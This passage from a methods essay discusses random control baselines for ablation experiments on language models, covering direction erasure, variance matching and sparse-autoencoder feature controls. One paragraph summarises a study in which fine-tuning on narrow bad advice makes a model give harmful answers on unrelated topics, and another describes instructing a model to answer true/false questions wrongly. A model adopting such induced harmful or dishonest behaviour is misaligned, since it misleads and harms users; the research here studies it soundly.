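| LEACE | 41 | 48.20% | 56.54% | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Random removal lowered accuracy more than INLP did, so by the original rule the INLP experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. With the milder methods, random removal barely changed accuracy, while targeted erasure lowered it by 9 to 12 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the milder methods are more precise. They report a single run but say repeated runs gave similar results.

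The similarity columns suggest that INLP also failed because the control matched the number of directions it used rather than the number of dimensions it removed. Random directions are almost never redundant, so removing 738 of them leaves 30 of 768 dimensions. This predicts a similarity of √(30/768), or 0.20, close to the 0.19 in the table. INLP's 738 directions were partly redundant and lowered the rank of the test vectors (the number of dimensions they span) by only 425, so the control removed far more than INLP did. For fine-grained parts of speech, the nominal count was 900, which exceeds BERT's 768 dimensions, so the control would have deleted the whole vector. Accuracy there fell to 4.67%. Matching dimensions requires counting the rank of the projection that the erasure applies, not the number of directions used to build it.

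The mismatch can overturn a conclusion. When BERT could see the word, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove 585 directions for fine-grained parts of speech, which left accuracy at 12.31%. The random control, Rand, left it much higher, at 56.47%. In the re-test, INLP happened to need 765 directions and left accuracy at 14.6%, while Rand left it at 4.86%, so the comparison no longer gave evidence that BERT uses this property.

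Even when two ablations are correctly matched on rank, the edits can differ in size. For an orthogonal projection such as mean projection, the squared similarity is the share of a vector's squared length that survives. The 41 mean-projection directions therefore removed about a third of the squared length, and the 41 random ones removed about a twentieth. This gap may explain part of the 12-point difference in accuracy.

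### Choosing k and drawing more than once

Removing random directions does more damage as k grows, so it is better to plot both effects against k than to compare them only where the erasure ends. Jiang did this for the small models described earlier. On the bracket task, erasing the nesting depth used all 100 directions allowed, out of 128. This erasure reduced the transformer's relative accuracy by 0.93, while removing 100 random directions reduced it by 0.59. At 32 directions the losses were 0.83 and 0.04, which is much clearer evidence. For the LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, removing 32 random directions already reduced relative accuracy by 0.28, so the same k did not work equally well for every model.

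When k is very small, the opposite problem arises, and an ablation can remove too little to show whether the model uses a property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a few random directions had no effect on accuracy, and often neither did removing the property under test. In one model, they erased the correct answer so that a linear probe could no longer detect it, yet accuracy moved by only 1.57 points from 79.79%. They argue that the erasure probably removed too little, because the vectors hold the same information many times over. That casts doubt on another result from *Amnesic Probing*, which concluded that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries after INLP had removed only 22 to 36 directions.

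Rozanova and colleagues also warn against relying on a single random draw. When they kept as few as three random directions and deleted everything else, some draws matched the full model's accuracy and others fell far below it. The draws barely differed when they removed only a few directions. But a null that deletes 738 of 768 dimensions keeps a random 30, so its result could depend heavily on which 30 they are.

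A study of harmful fine-tuning shows how both problems can affect a striking result. Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the part of the residual stream responsible. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Projecting this subspace out throughout fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers left them at 27.5%.

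As Nadaf notes, the random control matches the operation but not how much the model uses the subspace. Eight random dimensions out of this model's 5,120 hold only 0.16% of the variance on average. Applying the projection to a subspace that the model uses heavily might prevent harmful answers by disrupting learning in general. There is some evidence for this, since the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was training on. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model trained on harmless data under the same projection did learn its task, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence because the score measures alignment in both cases.

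Nadaf also drew the random subspace only once, so the confidence interval for the random arm reflects variation between prompts but not between subspaces. Most draws would probably have had little effect, given how small a share of the variance they capture. A more important missing control is a subspace unrelated to recklessness that accounts for as much of the residual stream's variance as the persona subspace.

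### Matching the variance removed

For a single direction, the variance is easy to match in principle. Jiang draws 10,000 isotropic directions, computes the variance along each, and keeps the 200 whose variance is closest to that of the probe's direction. The variances should differ by no more than 20%, but the procedure allows a larger difference if fewer than 200 directions qualify. On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, while deleting these control directions barely reduced it.

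The match may be looser than 20% in practice. Jiang reports that most probe directions carry tens of times as much variance as a random direction. Isotropic draws almost never reach that level. Even if all the variance lay along a single axis, fewer than 1 draw in 10,000 would carry more than 16 times the average. For those probes, the 200 closest controls probably had much less variance than the probe, so the controls' harmlessness is weaker evidence than it looks. Reporting the variance along the controls that the procedure kept would show whether this happened.

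A more reliable way to match the candidate's variance is to draw one direction with more variance and one with less, then rotate gradually from the first to the second. The variance along the rotating vector changes continuously, so it must equal the candidate's at some angle. Repeating this with new pairs gives enough exact matches to build the null distribution.

The variance is also worth measuring when ablating the candidate has almost no effect. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the direction of a parity probe carried no more variance than a random direction, and ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. The ablation had removed almost nothing, so this small effect doesn't show that the model makes no use of parity. Erasing about 255 directions found by probes lowered the same model's relative accuracy by 0.89, compared with 0.013 for random directions. The parity probe's direction carried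 so little variance partly because fitting a probe on standardised coordinates and converting it back gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results if the probe's direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

### Directions shaped like the activations

Another approach is to draw controls that follow the spread of the activations. Multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by Σ^(1/2), the matrix whose square is the activation covariance Σ, gives a vector with covariance Σ. Dividing this vector by its length gives a direction weighted towards the axes along which the activations vary most. The researcher can avoid computing the matrix root by taking a sample of activations, subtracting their mean, multiplying each one by an independent standard normal number, and adding up the results.

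Suppose, for example, that one axis of a 1,000-dimensional space has a variance of 100 and the other 999 have 0.1 each, so the first axis accounts for about half the total variance. Ablating an isotropic random direction removes 0.1% of the variance on average, while ablating a covariance-shaped one removes about 17% on average.

Daniel (2024) tested this kind of direction on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens. The experiment pushed activations a fixed distance along a direction, rather than ablating them, and measured the KL divergence of the output. Some earlier work had pushed each activation towards a randomly generated one, but Daniel points out that this partly subtracts the original activation, which is harmful in itself. Daniel instead used the difference between two randomly generated activations with the mean and covariance of real ones.

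Pushes along these directions changed the output much more than isotropic pushes of the same length, and nearly as much as pushes along the difference between two real activations. Because the lengths were equal, the gap shows that GPT-2 is more sensitive, per unit of length, to pushes along directions in which its activations vary. In a projection experiment, a covariance-shaped control would therefore change the output more than an isotropic one, both because it removes more of the activation and because each unit removed has a larger effect.

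Daniel also pushed along the decoder directions of autoencoder features that were inactive in the text. In every dictionary, these had a larger average effect than isotropic directions. Compared with the covariance-shaped baseline, the results varied by dictionary. Features from dictionaries with few active features per token had larger effects, while features from some dictionaries had smaller effects than the baseline. Daniel suggests that the stronger features may just align better with the high-variance axes. So a larger effect than isotropic directions doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder has learned anything beyond what the covariance matrix provides.

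A comparison with covariance-shaped controls will understate the candidate's effect if the candidate lies near a high-variance axis, because many of the draws will point partly along the candidate. The researcher can avoid this by projecting the candidate out of each draw before scaling it to unit length. In models with massive activations, which the previous section described, one axis may hold nearly all the variance. The draws would then lie along nearly the same direction, so taking more of them would add little information.

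### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

Unlike Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label controls in the previous section, none of these controls goes through the fitting that produced the candidate. For each scrambled-label control, the researcher keeps the same activations, reassigns the labels at random, fits a direction exactly as before, and ablates it.

The kind of direction that shuffling the labels produces depends on the fitting method. If the candidate is a difference between two group means, shuffling splits the data into two random groups. The difference between their means is approximately Gaussian with covariance proportional to Σ, so this null is nearly the same as the covariance-shaped one. A regression probe instead divides out much of the covariance to predict the label efficiently, and on shuffled labels it often returns directions along which the data vary little.

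Zhao's experiment fits that description. Zhao fitted the directions with ridge regression, and those fitted to shuffled scores held much less variance than the one fitted to the real scores. In one model's vectors, a probe predicted the true score with an R² (the share of the score's variance that it explains) of 0.791. A new probe's R² was 0.499 after Zhao removed the direction fitted to the real scores, and 0.789 after Zhao removed one fitted to shuffled scores. The second edit was smaller as well as unrelated to the score, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to the labels alone.

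How easy a null is to beat also depends on the readout. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label directions reproduced most of the real direction's effect on a model's answers, but Zhao's had almost no effect. One likely reason is that Zhao edited stored vectors and measured how well a new probe could predict the score from them. There is no particular reason to expect a direction fitted to noise to contain information about the score, so it is an easy null to beat with that readout. It can still disturb a running model, because later layers may use that direction for something else.

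### Checking what each ablation did

A random control that has no effect on the behaviour under study may not have changed the model's output at all. Jalal-Kamali (2026) checked for this in *From Behavior to Mechanism* by comparing the generated text as well as the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, often answered mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction for this behaviour on half of the requests, projected it out at all 80 layers, and tested the model on the other half, then swapped the halves.

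Ablating the fitted direction reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in the first test, and from 23 to 5 in the second. Ablating a random direction gave counts of 19 and 23. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first test and 44 in the second, so it affected the output but had little effect on how often the model asked clarifying questions.

This check takes little compute and is worth copying, but it is easy to pass. A model that always picks the most likely next token can produce a different response after a tiny edit, because one changed word affects all the words after it. Jalal-Kamali describes the random direction as having equal norm. Matching norms matters when an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream, because the norm determines the size of the change. It has no effect on projection, because every direction has length 1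 and the amount removed depends on h·v. In a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions, a random direction removes on average about 0.01% of the squared length. Reporting the average squared length removed in each arm would show how unequal the two edits were, and reporting the KL divergence would show how much each edit changed the output.

The candidate's ablation also needs a check, because removing a direction may not remove the information that a probe reads from it. Jiang gives a two-dimensional example. Suppose the residual stream stores a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. Although y is still present, the model fails at the task if later layers use the first coordinate, and works as before if they use the second.

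The real models behaved the same way. In 58 of the 60 runs in which Jiang removed a single direction and trained a new probe, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. An ablation with a larger effect than its null can therefore support the claim that the model depends on that direction, but not the claim that it needs the variable. To support the second claim, a researcher has to keep removing directions until a newly trained probe fails, then compare the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same rank.

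That longer test can also give a negative result. In one run on the parity task, removing 23 directions was enough to reduce a newly trained probe to 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

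## Random features from trained and untrained dictionaries

The most common control for a sparse autoencoder feature is another feature from the same dictionary. If the candidate is a set of 16 features, the researcher draws 16 others uniformly at random and ablates them with the same formula. The results of many such draws form the null distribution for testing whether ablating the candidate does more harm than ablating other features from the dictionary.

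Random features resemble the candidate more closely than random directions do because they are also learned. Their decoder directions tend to be ones along which the model's activations vary. Ablating a random feature, like ablating the candidate, removes a specific amount at a few tokens and nothing elsewhere.

However, the comparison only works if the control features fire.

### Controls that never fire

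Suppose that 80 of a dictionary's 16,384 features fire at each token. The average feature then fires at about 0.5% of tokens. If ten random features fire independently, the chance that all ten are inactive at a given token is (1 − 80/16,384)¹⁰, or about 95%. The independence assumption matters little, because the figure would be higher if the features tended to fire together and would still be about 95% if no two of them ever did.

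Ablating a feature that is inactive at every edited position changes nothing. More generally, according to Guo and colleagues, if decoder directions have length 1, the squared size of the edit to a whole prompt is the sum of the feature's squared activations over the edited positions.

A null built from randomly chosen dictionary features can consist almost entirely of zeros, because ablating a feature that doesn't fire has no effect. Suppose a researcher edits only the last token of each prompt, and the prompts come from a template that always ends in the same word. Each feature will then tend to fire at that token on nearly every prompt or on hardly any. In the extreme case, the same 80 features fire at the end of every prompt, and a null of 100 single-feature controls contains, on average, less than one that fires. If effects are measured by KL divergence, a candidate that fires and changes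 the output even slightly will have a larger effect than nearly all the controls. The resulting small p-value shows only that the candidate fires on the task, which the researcher could have found without ablating anything.

Wider dictionaries can make the problem worse. With 80 of 65,536 features active, ten random ones would all be inactive at almost 99% of tokens. Denser dictionaries reduce the problem but don't remove it. Noël examined dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, that have 22 to 445 active features per token. Even with 445 of 16,384 features active, ten random ones would all be inactive at about 76% of tokens.

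Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used random controls that matched the candidate set only in size. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, and searched a dictionary of 16,384 features for those that drive its answers. Their candidates ranked near the top both in how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe for truth and in how sensitive the model's answer was to their activations. Ablating 16 candidates flipped the answer between "True" and "False" on 12.1% of statements, compared with 0.8% for 16 random features.

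That 15-fold difference is hard to interpret. If 80 features fire at the token where the model answers, 16 random ones would all be silent there about 92% of the time. The KL divergence fits this explanation, since it averaged 0.11 for the candidates and was near zero for the random controls. (Active features with weak effects could also produce a divergence near zero.)

In a more informative comparison from the same paper, Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 features that aligned best with the probe. This removed 13.9% of the residual stream's norm, compared with 5.7% for the candidates, but changed only 6.1% of answers. These features were clearly active, so inactive controls or a larger edit can't explain why ablating the candidates changed twice as many answers. The comparison may understate the candidates' advantage over ordinary active features, because the probe's direction itself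 affects the answers. Projecting out that whole direction changed 18.1% of answers.

### Restricting the pool to active features

The remedy is to draw controls only from features that are active on the task. The researcher runs the intact model on the task prompts, records each feature's activations at the tokens that the ablation will edit, and removes from the pool any feature that is inactive at all of them. This requires one pass through the model and the encoder. All the edited tokens matter, even if the readout comes from the last token alone, because attention can carry the effect of an earlier edit there.

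Requiring a control feature to fire on a minimum share of prompts, such as 10%, works better than requiring it to fire just once. In 200 prompts of 50 tokens each, an average feature would fire at about 49 of the 10,000 tokens. A feature that fires at only one token would meet the weaker requirement, although ablating it changes nothing at the other 9,999. Controls that meet the 10% minimum may still fire much less often than the candidate, so the fuller remedy is to match them on firing frequency.

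With the pool restricted, beating these controls shows that ablating the candidate does more harm than ablating other features active on the task, rather than features in the dictionary generally. This is usually the more interesting claim, since we already expect an active feature to matter more to a prompt than a silent one.

Whichever pool the controls come from, the report should state how often they were active. For single features, it should give the share of controls that were ever active and the share of tokens at which each one was active. For sets, it should give the average number of members active at an edited token. In the example with 80 active features, a set of 16 random features would average 0.08 active members, so readers could see immediately that the random sets contained almost no active features to ablate.

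The candidate needs the same check, especially if the researcher selected it by its decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this selection method in a toy network that compresses 32 input variables into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the variables well. Bal trained dictionaries on the compressed vectors and matched each of the 22 variables with the feature whose decoder direction was closest to it. Bal then ablated each matched feature on inputs that contained only its variable. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 ablations had exactly zero effect because the matched feature never fired in 500 samples.

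Most of those 17 features were poor matches, with a cosine similarity below the 0.90 that Bal requires. In a later run with stricter numerical controls, 18 of the 22 variables had a match above 0.90, and 3 of the 18 matched features never fired. The later run gives a better estimate of how often a seemingly good match never fires in a poor dictionary.

Even a well-trained dictionary had 2 silent matches out of 22, both with cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy network had stored some pairs of variables in opposite directions along one axis, and the dictionary had learned a single feature for each of these axes. A similarity score that ignores sign matches that feature to both variables, but the feature fires for only one of them. Ablating it had no effect on the output for the other variable because there was nothing to remove. The network still used the direction, since pushing the vector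 along it with the correct sign changed the output for that variable. Bal recommends reporting, beside every ablation effect, the share of samples on which the feature fired, so that readers can distinguish a weak effect from an ablation that removed nothing.

Cho and colleagues ran this kind of check on Llama dictionary features that they had selected by decoder direction alone. All 2,872 features fired on the expected token at least once in 4,096 sequences.

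### Frozen and untrained dictionaries

Control features from the candidate's own dictionary went through the same training as the candidate, so they can't show whether that training achieved anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a reason to test this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on synthetic vectors built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models, three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance.

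For real models, where nobody knows the true directions, they compared trained dictionaries with three partly random ones. The first has a frozen decoder, which keeps its random starting directions while only the encoder is trained. The second has a soft-frozen decoder, which is trained, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has a frozen encoder, which keeps the random weights that determine which contexts activate each feature, while the thresholds and decoder directions are trained.

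One of their tests was causal editing on the RAVEL benchmark. To edit the fact that Paris is in France, for example, the researchers replace some of the feature activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A learned mask determines which features to replace. The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of one score for changing the target fact and another for leaving other facts unchanged.

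The table gives results for one type of dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active per token.

| Dictionary | What can learn | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and decoder directions within limits | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | Thresholds and decoder directions | 0.475 | 0.641 |
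| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.430 | 0.562 |

In the paper's headline comparison for causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.72, a difference well within the variation between training runs. But the other two partly random dictionaries did clearly worse. Across three combinations of model and layer, the fully trained dictionary scored significantly higher on causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

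The gap is larger than it looks because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, failing the first part of the score and passing the second. The frozen decoder's 0.562 exceeds that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained dictionary's score does. At layer 19 of the same model, every dictionary, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Probably none of those edits worked well, so the tie is weak evidence that random features are as good as trained ones.

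A soft-frozen direction is also not fully random, because training can still turn it a long way towards something useful. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with some direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the constraint lowered the causal editing score, from 0.728 at a minimum cosine of 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95.

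Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of containing a close match to any particular direction in the model, so they are right that a good score can't prove such a match exists. The results do not show that features with random directions work as well as trained ones.

Noël compared dictionaries using ordinary ablation of single features, measuring each feature's effect as the KL divergence divided by the norm of the vector removed. (Without that division, one of Noël's other comparisons reverses.) Each comparison used 240 features per dictionary and took the median ratio of this measure over all pairs of features, one from each dictionary. Trained features had 2.10 times the effect of features from an untrained dictionary (95% interval 1.84 to 2.42), but only 1.19 times the effect of features from a soft-frozen dictionary under the same 0.8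 constraint (interval 1.02 to 1.39).

The twofold advantage and the tie in causal editing come from comparisons with different controls, so they need not conflict. The tie is with a soft-frozen decoder, and Noël also found little advantage over that control. In a stricter comparison, which paired features from dictionaries with the same starting weights and training settings, the ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.27 that included a ratio of 1, or no advantage. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, the ratio rose to 1.36. In both studies, trained dictionaries clearly outperformed those with fully random directions, and their advantage shrank as training was allowed to change the random directions more.

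Differences between the readouts could explain the rest. Causal editing changes many features at once, and the mask selects those that work well together. Causal editing also counts successful edits, so making each feature stronger adds nothing once the answer has changed. Suppose an answer changes when its logit moves by 3. Ten features that each move it by 0.5 are enough, but so are ten that each move it by 0.42. The causal editing score would miss this 19% advantage per feature, but ablating one feature at a time and measuring the size of the effect would show it. Similarly, Noël makes no claim about RAVEL because RAVEL replaces activations and scores the answers, instead of removing one feature and measuring a magnitude.

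The size of the advantage also depends on how the dictionaries are trained. Noël compared four dictionaries with unrestricted decoders against two soft-frozen ones, and the eight ratios ranged from 1.01 to 2.30. The largest came from a dictionary with half as many active features. Each of its features contributes more to the reconstruction, so ablating one removes more. An untrained control should therefore have the same number of active features per token as the trained dictionary. All of these dictionaries were trained on only 12 million tokens, compared with 500 million for those of Korznikov and colleagues, and the ratios may differ at larger scales. Somewhat reassuringly, Google's much more extensively trained dictionary had a similar advantage over the untrained one, at 2.27.

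A claim about a single feature needs controls from a trained dictionary as well as an untrained one, because the untrained dictionary alone is an easy null to beat. If a typical trained feature has twice the effect of a typical untrained one per unit of edit, a candidate with twice the effect of the untrained controls is an ordinary trained feature. The untrained dictionary is the right control for a claim about the method, such as that sparse autoencoders find directions the model is more sensitive to than random ones.

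### Randomised networks

A researcher can also randomise the language model itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The title refers to a similar check from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested.

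In one example, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's vectors much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT also beat chance, and the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. Presumably random weights preserve enough information about which words are in a review for a probe to use. So failing the test doesn't show that the trained model lacks the information. The paper makes that point about parts of speech, which a probe can often predict from the token embeddings alone.

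Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

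Features from randomised models, however, tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, even in late layers, while those from trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens as depth increased. A clear description of a candidate feature that fires only on the word "Paris" is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything about Paris, since a dictionary for a random network could contain a similar feature.

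This null is less useful for ablation experiments. A randomised model does no better than chance at the task, so ablating its features can't lower accuracy much. The null effects would be close to zero, as with silent controls, and almost any candidate that harms the trained model would have a larger effect. Heap and colleagues found the same difficulty with a measure of how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions. They consider the measure meaningful only for the trained model, because a randomised model predicts very badly with or without the dictionary.

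A feature in the trained model has no counterpart in a randomised one, so the researcher can only repeat the whole procedure on each randomised network, by training a dictionary, searching for the best feature and measuring it, and then compare the winners. This is a useful check on whether the search tends to produce impressive features in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing such a test as a low bar, and also suggests milder nulls, such as reinitialising one block of layers or using a partially trained checkpoint. A checkpoint that can already partly do the task is probably the best choice for ablation, because its accuracy has room to fall. A larger effect in the finished model would show that later training increased the model's dependence on features of this kind, but the researcher would still need controls from the finished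 model to show that the candidate matters more than the model's other features.

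## Matching on how often a feature fires

After a researcher drops silent features from the pool, the remaining controls may still fire much less often than the candidate. If the candidate fires on 90% of prompts and a typical control fires on 10%, ablating the candidate can change the output on nine times as many prompts. The researcher can remove this advantage by frequency matching, which means choosing controls that fire about as often as the candidate. Before matching, the researcher has to decide how to average the effect and which text to count firings on.

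### Averaging over tokens or over firings

Suppose a researcher ablates a feature throughout 100,000 tokens of text and adds up the increase in prediction loss. Dividing the total by 100,000 gives the effect per token, and dividing it by the number of tokens at which the feature fires gives the effect per firing. The per-token effect equals the per-firing effect times the firing frequency, so only the per-token effect scales with frequency.

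Two invented features can therefore swap rank:

| Feature | Firings | Loss added per firing | Total loss added | Loss added per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Common | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.002 |

The common feature has 4 times the effect per token, but the rare one has 25 times the effect per firing. The per-token figure is evidence of how much the model's overall performance on this text depends on the feature, while the per-firing figure is evidence of how much the model relies on the feature when it is active. Someone studying a feature for a rare language would probably want the per-firing figure, because the per-token figure would be small even if the model could not handle that language without the feature.

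If the model gives one answer per prompt and the ablation edits only the final token, how often a feature fires at that token also limits how far accuracy can fall. Ablating a feature that fires there on 30% of prompts can't change the answers to the other 70%, so it can't lower accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. This limit doesn't apply to a candidate that fires there on every prompt.

Frequency still matters when effects are averaged per firing, because an average over few firings is noisy. If the added loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across firings, the standard error is 0.03 for the rare feature above and 0.003 for the common one. A null made of rare controls would be too wide for a common candidate, and a rare candidate could stand out from common controls just because its average is imprecise. Matching on the number of firings gives the candidate and its controls similar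 precision.

Whether frequency matching makes the null harder or easier to beat depends on the dictionary, because frequent features tend to have larger effects in some real dictionaries and smaller effects in others. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated each feature's average effect from gradients in 20 dictionaries of four types, and counted the features with the highest estimates as causal. In three of the types, features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. The correlation was +0.74 in the fourth type, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token. They suggest that TopK's rule ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires.

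### Which text to count on

How often a feature fires depends on which contexts you measure it on. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorted tokens in context into 510 clusters and looked for features that were active on at least 80% of a cluster's contexts. It found such a feature for 259 clusters, and almost all of these features were active on less than 5% of baseline contexts. One was active on 90% of its cluster's contexts but 0.2% of baseline contexts.

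Suppose a candidate like that fires at the final token of 180 out of 200 task prompts. If the researcher matches on ordinary text, the controls will be features that fire at about 0.2% of ordinary tokens. If they are equally rare on the task, each will fire at the final token of 0.4 prompts on average, so most won't fire at any of the final tokens. Editing all 50 tokens of every prompt would help only a little, because a typical control would fire at 20 of the 10,000 tokens. The null would still be close to zero, even though the controls exactly match the candidate's frequency on ordinary text.

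Statistics from general text can be a poor guide to which features a task uses. Sarkar and Deka tested their gradient scores against 56 features of Pythia-70M that earlier research had linked to subject–verb agreement. When they computed the scores on agreement prompts, the top 5% of the dictionary contained 55 of the 56. On general text, the top 5% contained about 4% of them, roughly what a random 5% of the dictionary would contain. The scores depend on the slope of the readout as well as on activation, so they measure frequency only indirectly, but a feature that never fires on a text always scores zero there.

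Matching on task text keeps the controls active, but suitable controls may be scarce. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that fire at the final token on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and do so consistently across different versions of the task. They found between 4 and 78 such features in dictionaries of about 65,000, depending on the task and the dictionary. A candidate from the smallest set would have only three equally consistent controls, and those might well contribute to the task too. If so, comparing the candidate with them would hide any effect they share.

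One way to keep such features out is to require that a control's most associated next token differ from the candidate's, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does. The remaining controls may be features that fire on almost any text. When the same study ranked features by raw frequency, every top feature had "the" as its most associated token. Such features are active on the task without being specific to it, and ablating them may do a lot of general damage.

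The main argument for matching on ordinary text is that the comparison then includes the candidate's concentration on the task. In the earlier example of a digit feature, the candidate's advantage was 120-fold with ordinary-text matching and 6-fold with task matching. It is better to report both advantages, because the ratio between them, 20, shows how much of the larger one comes from the candidate firing more often on the task. The report should also give the controls' firing frequency on the task in each case, so readers can see whether the ordinary-text controls were nearly silent.

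The text a researcher uses for matching can also fall between the two. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studied how Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself after steering pushes its activations off course. For 26 candidate features, the study drew three control sets matched on frequency and mean activation, both measured on the model's unsteered answers. The rate of self-correction was 3.8% without ablation, 2.8% with the candidates ablated, and 4.2% with the controls ablated. The unsteered answers are close to the task, but they may contain little self-correction. A feature that fires mainly during self-correction would rarely fire in them, so controls matched to that low frequency could be much less active than the candidate during the experiment.

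Whichever text the researcher chooses should come from many documents. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 118 of the 600 selected features had the same associated token, the "send" in "Townsend". This token occurred 140 times in the text used to select features, all in one article, and never in the text used for the ablation test.

### The matching procedure

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* provides a good model for the matching itself:

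1. Compute each feature's firing frequency on the chosen text, at the tokens that the ablation will edit.
2. Drop dead features, meaning those whose frequency is below a stated threshold.
3. Convert the remaining frequencies to percentile ranks within the dictionary.
4. Match each candidate with the unused control closest to it in rank. If no unused control lies within the tolerance, drop the candidate.
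5. Report the share of candidates that kept a match and the remaining difference in frequency.

Dropping dead features before ranking matters because they would otherwise fill the lowest ranks. In one public dictionary for Pythia-410M, Sarkar and Deka found that 58% of features fired on at most 1 token in 10,000. Ranking the whole dictionary would put all the live features in the top 42% of ranks. A tolerance of 5 percentile points would then allow a difference of about 12 percentile points as measured among the live features alone.

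*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used this procedure to compare features that make up a large share of a dictionary's activation with the other features. It measured the remaining imbalance as a standardised mean difference, the difference between the two groups' mean frequencies divided by the standard deviation of frequency. The table shows how the tolerance affected the result.

| Tolerance in rank | Pairs kept | Imbalance in frequency | Difference in outcome (percentage points) |
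|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |

The study's main analysis uses the tolerance of 0.10, which removes 89% of the original imbalance. Tightening it to 0.05 removes most of the remaining imbalance but loses another 14% of the pairs. Medical statisticians often treat a standardised difference below 0.1 as acceptable, and the loosest tolerance does not meet that threshold.

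The outcome here is how accurately a language model, given a written explanation of a feature, can rank three examples by how strongly they activate it. This accuracy has no built-in dependence on how often the feature fires, whereas a per-token ablation effect is proportional to that frequency, so an ablation study needs a closer match in frequency itself.

Features with similar frequency ranks can fire at very different frequencies. Suppose the feature at the 94th percentile fires on 2% of tokens and the one at the 99th fires on 10%. Even if the two were otherwise identical, the first would have a fifth of the per-token effect. Reporting the ratio of mean frequencies would reveal this difference, and matching on the logarithm of frequency would prevent it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* takes the second approach in a smaller experiment that pushes the residual stream along feature directions.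 It picks controls by log firing count and decoder length, and excludes any whose direction has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.10 with the candidate's. The cosine limit also helps exclude near-copies of the candidate.

The pairs a study loses are rarely a random sample. Features that dominate a dictionary's activation tend to fire often, so those without a match are probably the most frequent, and the matched result doesn't cover them. Losses for other reasons also matter. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lost only 4 of its 600 features for lack of a control, but another 191 because their associated token was too rare in the test text. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining features. Counting the 191 as failures would have lowered that to 31%.

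Pair matching suits a comparison between two groups of features. To test a single candidate, the researcher needs many controls and can draw them from every feature within the tolerance. With 16,000 live features and a tolerance of 5 percentile points, a candidate in the middle of the ranking has about 1,600 possible controls. A candidate at the 99th percentile has about 960, and five-sixths of them fire less often than the candidate. To test a set of features, the researcher draws a different control for each member and repeats this to build the null distribution.

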